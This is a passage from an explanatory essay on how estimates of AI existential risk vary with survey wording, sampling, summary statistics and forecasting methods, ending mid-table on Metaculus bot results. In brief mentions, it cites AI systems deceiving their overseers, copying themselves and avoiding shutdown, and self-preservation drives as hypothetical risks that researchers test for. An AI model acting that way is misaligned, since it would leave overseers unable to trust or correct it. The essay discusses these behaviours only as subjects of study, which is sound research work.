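Most of the numbers people quote for AI risk come from surveys, whose results depend on how the organisers word the questions and who chooses to answer, as well as on what the respondents know. In the largest AI Impacts survey, the organisers asked randomly chosen groups about extinction in different ways, which makes it possible to separate some of these influences.

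### One outcome, several questions

AI Impacts reached about 18,500 researchers by email for the 2023 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about the worst outcomes: the question about five long-run outcomes and one about the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts randomly assigned three versions of the second question, which differed in the cause or the time limit.

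| Cause and time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction. Another is a war fought with weapons that AI designed. The probability in the second row therefore shouldn't exceed the one in the first, but the median answer is twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between the means of groups this size. The smaller 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for these two versions. Mentioning loss of control probably makes disaster easier to imagine.

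The question format mattered more. On the five-outcome question, the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. Almost the same people averaged about 16.6% across the three extinction questions. If anything, the 9% should have been the higher figure, because respondents to that question had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and "extremely bad" can include disasters other than extinction. The number of options may explain the difference. The principle of indifference gives one of five outcomes a lower starting probability than a yes-or-no claim, and respondents with little idea of the answer may have reasoned this way. The survey didn't test this explanation.

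Forecasts of dates depended even more on how the question was asked. When AI Impacts gave experts a probability and asked how many years it would take for machines to be that likely to outperform humans at every task, the answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. When it gave them the number of years and asked for the probability, the answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Combining both formats put the 50% date at 2047, but a similar-sounding question about automating every *occupation* put it at 2116. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

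AI Impacts argues that the risk figures are more robust, because all four questions about the worst outcomes had medians of 5% or 10%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while many of the answers around it change. The means for the same four questions ranged from 9% to 19.4%.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but has been slow to publish the results. Katja Grace, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that they "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In March 2026, the creator of a Manifold prediction market on the next survey's median, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline to wait for the results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial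 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The most widely quoted figures therefore reflect researchers' views less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

Opinion may have changed a good deal since 2023, when 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. But the two surveys asked different questions, and a person can be more optimistic about a future with slower progress and still oppose any policy to bring it about.

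### Why the median and the mean differ

Headlines about the 2023 survey mostly said that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, which is the median. The mean of the same 1,321 answers was three times as high. Ten invented answers with a similar pattern show why:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 45%, 70%.

The median is 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%. The mean is 15.9%, and the two highest answers account for nearly three quarters of it. If the two people in the middle had said 2%, the median would have dropped to 2% but the mean only to 15.3%.

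Whether opinion appears to have changed can even depend on whether a report uses the mean or the median. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell by about a third, from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

The median is the better summary of what a typical researcher thinks. The best probability to draw from the whole group may not be 5%, because it depends on how one thinks opinions should be pooled. Reporting the spread also helps. On the five-outcome question, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

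### Who answered, and who didn't

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most emails from strangers asking for work. She suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer, and noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.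 Other critics pointed to the organisation's funding from groups linked to effective altruism.

Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the five-outcome question, which produced the lowest mean. The three extinction questions don't contain the assumption, and they drew higher answers. Meeting van Erven's objection by naming a mechanism wouldn't necessarily have lowered the answers, because the version that did name one, loss of control, got the highest answers of all. But he is right that respondents may have had very different events in mind. Dietterich also doubted that many of them had done a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough estimates. Grace replied that it is still worth knowing whether AI researchers think the risk is real.

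Mitchell's suspicion was partly correct. AI Impacts looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, women at 66%, and people working in industry at 61%. But the median answer to the extinction questions was 5% for both academics and people in industry, and heavily cited researchers expected human-level machines at about the same time as other respondents.

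Such checks compare people's careers, but the greater worry is that people with different opinions responded at different rates. AI Impacts' best evidence on this comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction, and their median was also 5%, compared with 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions.

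This evidence can't rule out that people who find the whole subject silly deleted the email. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the median for everyone AI Impacts reached would be below the headline figure of 5%. Nobody knows whether respondents and non-respondents differ by those nine percentage points.

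About a thousand published AI researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%. Even if everyone who didn't respond would have said zero, those thousand would still be nearly 6% of the people AI Impacts reached. The survey is therefore good evidence that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that the typical researcher would say 5% rather than 2%.

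### From 5% to one in 15 million

The team behind the 2022 forecasting tournament found the largest known effect of wording in an experiment on college graduates. When the researchers asked for the risk from AI as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. Another group first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

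A box for a percentage encourages people to write whole numbers between 0 and 100, and 5 feels like a small one. The "1 in X" form makes it as easy to write 1 in a million as 1 in 20. The lightning example may also have worked as an anchor, a number that people start from and adjust. Because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, nobody can tell which had more effect. The experiment also doesn't show that the lower answer is better. A person who says 1 in 15 million is claiming that the AI disaster is one-fiftieth as likely as the death by lightning in the example, and that claim needs good evidence too.

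AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were this suggestible. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would have written 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why she would write 5%. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but a weaker one against anchoring, because someone who has never settled on a probability has no figure to round and may take one from the format. AI Impacts also points out that, to its knowledge, nobody has repeated the experiment, and that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or higher numbers. Grace and colleagues accept that the effect might apply to AI researchers to some extent. Giving half of the next sample the lightning example would be an easy and direct test.

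Earlier surveys can also act as anchors. The background notes for the 2022 tournament listed seven existing estimates of AI risk, and four of them were 5%.

Asking for answers in words instead of numbers avoids the problem of formats, but people can use the same word for different probabilities. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two thirds of respondents to a US poll saw at least a moderate risk. One person may call a 1% chance of the end of humanity a moderate risk, while another may reserve the term for 30%.

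### Panels with other experts and other outcomes

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

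| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two questions about 2100 describe different scenarios and should have different answers, so the factor of five between the figures is not a wording effect. The gap suggests that two experts can agree about how dangerous a given kind of AI would be and still have very different overall probabilities, because one expects faster progress. Suppose these were the only two scenarios and someone accepted the panel's medians. If she gave rapid progress a 30% chance, her overall probability for 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. At 80%, it would be 8.4%.

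The only earlier result for the same outcome and date is the AI experts' median of 12% in the 2022 tournament, where the question didn't specify a scenario. The new panel's median is a little lower, even assuming rapid progress. The two groups are made up of different people, so the lower median doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The AI Impacts figures aren't comparable because they are based on a different definition of the bad outcome.

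A February 2026 survey used wording much closer to that of AI Impacts. Before that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers made public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the next 100 years, the median was 5%, equal to the lowest answer among the 59, and the mean was 14.4%.

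Most of this difference probably comes from who was asked. People join this field because they already think the risk is high, as the organisers acknowledge when they caution readers about the results. The specialists may also know the arguments better, but the survey can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of selection. They also disagreed about what the question meant. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans as they exist today were gone but human preferences still shaped it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but didn't think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad.

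*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and read one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. Over three rounds, the experts considered 24 risks and, for each one, spread their probability over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In a scenario where nobody adds new safeguards, their average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the risks, including 21.5% for AI systems that acquire dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards, it stayed above 10% for five risks.

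These figures are much higher than the 0.08% and 1% that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for 2030, but the Delphi study's threshold for "catastrophic" is far lower, starting at a million deaths. The study's scale may also have raised the numbers, since an even split over its five levels gives catastrophe 20%. The 18 risks also overlap. A bioweapon designed with AI, for example, could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability. Their probabilities therefore can't be combined as if the risks were independent, which would turn a 10% chance of each into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. According to the study, small changes to the definitions of the levels could move a risk across the 10% line.

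### Whether the respondents know the arguments

An AI researcher might give a low probability of catastrophe because she has studied the arguments for expecting one and rejected them, or because she has never come across them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which is more common. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. About one in ten worked on AI safety, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with.

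He asked about terms including "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In his table of results, 63% had never heard of the term or knew nothing about it beyond the name, compared with 33% for the "AI alignment problem" and 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. His abstract gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as only 21%, which contradicts the table, where 37% knew at least a little about it. The participants who knew least about safety concepts were also the least concerned.

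Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may be good advice, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. Recruiting the safety researchers separately probably strengthened that pattern. People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so at least 14% accepted much of what "instrumental convergence" means while knowing little or nothing about the term.

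Field measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities, and the choice of statement matters here too. In his survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but a headline based on either statement alone would misrepresent people who hold both.

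### An audience before and after a lecture

An hour's discussion shouldn't change survey answers much if they reflect settled knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested this at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised the book's case in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered the same survey before and after.

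They chose among seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the ranges' midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Answers changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject; nine raised their answer and none lowered it, with an average rise of 12 points. Among ten self-described experts, nobody raised their answer and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to show much.

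The newcomers may have learned something. They may also have had no settled opinion and followed a persuasive speaker, or felt some pressure to agree with him. An evening with an equally persuasive sceptic would help to distinguish these explanations. If newcomers then moved just as far in the other direction, their answers would mostly reflect whom they had heard last.

Even before the talk, the audience's median was about ten times that of AI Impacts' researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. Kestin and Soares also added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes a bad outcome more likely. The answer ranges may have pulled estimates upwards too, because the middle range was 40–60%, while a researcher's 5% would have fallen on the border between the lowest two. Nobody can say how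 much each contributed.

Their other main question shows the sample's effect more clearly, because it used the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction risk word for word, as earlier pollsters had. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with 70% of 1,001 US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some of the gap may come from the dates, since AI advanced a great deal between the surveys. But the audience and the undergraduates, surveyed two years apart at the same university, differed by more than 50 points.

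### Language models as respondents

In November 2026, Kauk, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' version of the question, about "future AI advances", word for word. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers. Because the outcome and wording match, the results can be compared with those of the 1,321 researchers.

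| | Researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 23.0 | 4.6 |

The models gave few extreme answers, so it hardly matters whether one quotes their median or their mean. Their closeness isn't a sign of accuracy, because developers train them on much of the same text. That text probably includes the AI Impacts survey and many articles about it, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. If so, 241 models add little more evidence than one, for the same reason that followers who repeat a guru's opinion add no evidence for it. Someone who asks several chatbots could easily, and wrongly, conclude that researchers have reached a consensus.

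More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. This could point to something beyond repetition, but price is a rough measure of ability, and expensive models may also differ in their training data. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, which counts against the idea that more thought leads to a higher probability.

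The match with the human survey isn't quite perfect either. Kauk's prompt went on to describe four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that deceive their overseers, and asked each model to pick the most likely. The models picked loss of control in 88% of answers. The researchers' question came with no such list. Since mentioning loss of control seems to have raised the researchers' answers, the list may also have raised the models'. Kauk tried only this one prompt. As a more revealing test, he suggests training models without any published estimates of the risk and seeing whether they still answer 10%.

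## Whether accuracy on short-term questions shows whom to trust on long-term risk

Surveys record opinions without testing how well the respondents predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave the same questions to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some questions were about the end of the century, while others would have answers within two or three years. The organisers could therefore check later whether the people who were most accurate on the short-term questions held any particular view on the long-term ones.

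Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote up their reasons. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other topic, and that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. People who gave high probabilities for AI risks also tended to give high ones for plagues and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement seems to come from people's general outlook on danger.

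Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem. They argue it is less so if people look for support for what they already believe, and do this more freely when the answer will come too late to prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. But the pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who thinks the danger begins only once AI surpasses humans would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

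Some participants blamed the format. One wrote in a comment on the announcement that feedback often took more than a week, and by then they had forgotten the details. The sample was also unusual. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. The gap between 3% and 0.38% may therefore overstate the difference between AI experts in general and superforecasters.

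### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring. A forecaster gives her own probability and also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and her score depends on how close those predictions come. The reasoning is that if everybody works hard on a question, and hard work leads towards the truth, then her best guess about another careful forecaster's answer is her own careful answer. This gives her a reason to do the research even though the event is decades away.

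*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two experiments on reciprocal scoring. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned people to answer without an incentive for accuracy, under an ordinary proper scoring rule, or under a rule that paid them for predicting the answers of a separate group of superforecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first. It was slightly less accurate than the second, though the difference could be due to chance, and its members spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the second group's. According to the review, this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters' answers stood in for the truth. In the second experiment, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies against COVID-19 would affect deaths.

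Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept these results in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but doubt that they carry over to AI catastrophe. They say the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way of guessing what others will say than making that effort. The first assumption fails if there is little evidence to find. The second may fail in any repeat of the tournament, because a participant could look up the published medians and write down 3% and 0.38% without thinking about AI.

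Reciprocal scoring has a further problem even in a first tournament. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10% but expects the others to say 1%. She should predict 1%, and she will score well if she is right about them. Since her own 10% estimate doesn't affect her score, the score measures how well she understands the other participants, which is useful to know but may have little to do with AI.

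The people who scored best in 2022 were less worried than the rest. Hadshar gives these medians for AI risk by 2100.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

These results favour the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world. But the superforecasters were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that they may know one another's thinking because they are a small community that talks a great deal. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it. Anyone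 with an unusual opinion is likely to make that mistake, whether or not the opinion is correct, so a low score for predicting others' forecasts is weak evidence against a high p(doom).

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. The superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

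Individual participants failed to outperform either of two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing between the two groups could have.

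The groups tied overall but differed on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual results of three tests of language models and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
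| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65, which would be the ratio for all four outcomes together if they were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the combined ratio is probably closer to the ratio for a single question.

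On climate technology, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, as they had with AI. A general tendency to expect rapid change would explain both results, so the experts' success with AI may not reflect any special insight.

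The superforecasters' expectation that AI would progress more slowly than it did also explains only part of their low estimate of the risk. Even assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 was a sixth of the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what such systems would do, which none of the 38 questions tested.

The institute also checked directly whether the more accurate participants held different views on long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and forecasts of the various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With at most 169 people, a true correlation below about 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from chance, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of anyone's skill. The study could therefore have missed a weak relationship, but it probably would have detected one strong enough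 to let a minister ignore one side.

More of the tournament's questions have answers due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

The outcomes of some newer forecasts are already known. In August and September 2025, LEAP, the institute's standing panel that Murphy and colleagues described, considered whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and people had solved only one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

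The sceptics on the panel had reasonable arguments. They cited the low rate of past solutions, and some said that AI would need a new architecture to have the necessary ideas. Others cited the rule that at least two years must pass between publication and the award, so a few of the low probabilities may have been estimates of whether the prize would be awarded rather than whether a proof would be found.

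In September 2026, as OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its internal system solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is another of the seven and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

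Williams also reports that superforecasters on the panel gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved before the end of 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was solved within that time. One event can't discredit a 10% forecast, but together with the Olympiad result, it makes it fairly clear that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. This doesn't show which group to trust, because in 2025 the experts had underestimated it just as much.

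The difference between the groups has since narrowed, at least on the speed of progress. In the panel's first three rounds of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and experts on 69% of the forecasts about AI progress. The superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round in April and May 2026. For one question, both groups forecast how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task in the hours a human expert would need. The record stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR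 reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They now expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. People with good forecasting records seem to respond to evidence about the speed of AI. Whether that changes their view of the risk depends on how much of the dispute was about speed.

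### Twenty-two people and the search for a deciding question

The institute had investigated this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Hadshar and her colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI. They found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

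The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics were not the main reason. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

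Participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

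The number is small partly for a mathematical reason. A coherent person can't expect evidence to move her in a known direction, because she would then already have moved. Hadshar and her colleagues illustrate what a relatively informative question looks like with a sceptic at 1% who gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, her probability of catastrophe rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.41%. The average is

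0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%,

which is where she started. Even after the more alarming answer, she would be far from someone at 20%. A single answer could still surprise both sides and move them a long way, but neither side expects that to happen.

The concerned participants would learn most from progress in research on controlling AI, and the sceptics from demonstrations of harmful behaviour or of new lethal technologies. Both groups would learn little from economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI ability, which are the easiest things to forecast and score.

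Despite their different headline forecasts, the sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar answers to some other questions. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

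The two groups reached these dates from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species extinct, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. A good score on questions about the next two years is weak evidence about the long-term reliability of either approach, because slow change is usually the right assumption over two years even if it turns out to be badly wrong over eighty.

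### How many questions it takes to catch an exaggerator

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general argument against relying on track records. They say that a forecaster could greatly exaggerate every rare danger without this ever showing in her scores. In their thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, answer many questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They estimate that each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the better Brier score.

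The calculation for the logarithmic score goes as follows. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. On a question with a true probability p below ε, G's expected score is worse than F's by

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

This averages about ε/4, or 0.0025, over values of p between 0 and 1%. Only one question in a hundred has a probability this low, so the average gap over all questions is 0.000025. Luck affects scores far more than this gap does. Even a perfect forecaster's score on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.5, because some likely events don't happen and some unlikely ones do.

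The thought experiment specifies that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". Each therefore has her own luck, and the difference between their scores on a pair of questions has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), about 0.71. To have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, F needs an average lead of 1.645 standard deviations, which takes

N = (1.645 × 0.71/0.000025)²

questions, or about two billion. (Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is a rough figure, 1/ε⁴, that leaves out constants.)

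Forecasting tournaments, however, give everybody the same questions, so the same luck affects everyone. If F and G both say 70% and the event doesn't happen, they get the same bad score. Their scores differ only on the one question in a hundred where the true probability is below 1%. Using the same questions therefore reduces the standard deviation of the difference in their scores from 0.71 to about 0.005, and the number of questions needed falls in proportion to its square.

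| Questions | Average gap | Standard deviation of the difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, any probability | 0.000025 | 0.71 | about 2 billion |
| The same for both, any probability | 0.000025 | 0.005 | about 100,000 |
| The same for both, all below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | about 1,000 |

The last row leaves out the 99% of questions on which F and G agree. A thousand questions are then roughly enough, because G says 1% every time and so expects ten of the thousand events to happen, but their true probabilities average half a percent, so only about five will. On shared questions the Brier score needs about as many questions as the logarithmic score, rather than ten thousand times as many.

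Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. Friedman and colleagues detected differences near the ends of the scale with only 380 questions, finding that rounding superforecasters' most extreme probabilities made those forecasts much less accurate.

The number of events needed to compare forecasters also depends on how much their probabilities differ. Suppose that for each of about 300 unrelated events of the same kind, one forecaster says 3% and the other says 0.38%, the two medians for extinction by 2100. If either probability is correct, the forecaster who gave it will get the better logarithmic score about 97% of the time. Smaller probabilities take more cases to test. The experts' probability of one in 5,000 for extinction by 2030 would look implausible by the usual 5% standard only after about 15,000 cases in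 a row without the event.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to expect exaggeration. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster without limit if she gives zero probability to something that happens, but only slightly if she overestimates the chance of a rare event. They say an unsure forecaster should therefore choose the higher end of her range. But she should report the average under a proper scoring rule, as they acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she should say about 0.5%. She should also act on that probability, so the scoring rule has not distorted her answer, even though 0.5% is far higher than one in a million.

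### AI forecasters and unfamiliar questions

A thousand rare-event questions are a lot for one person to answer, and a hundred thousand are too many. Finding enough questions is less of an obstacle. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. AI systems can answer that many questions, and in 2026 they became good enough for their answers to matter.

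Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
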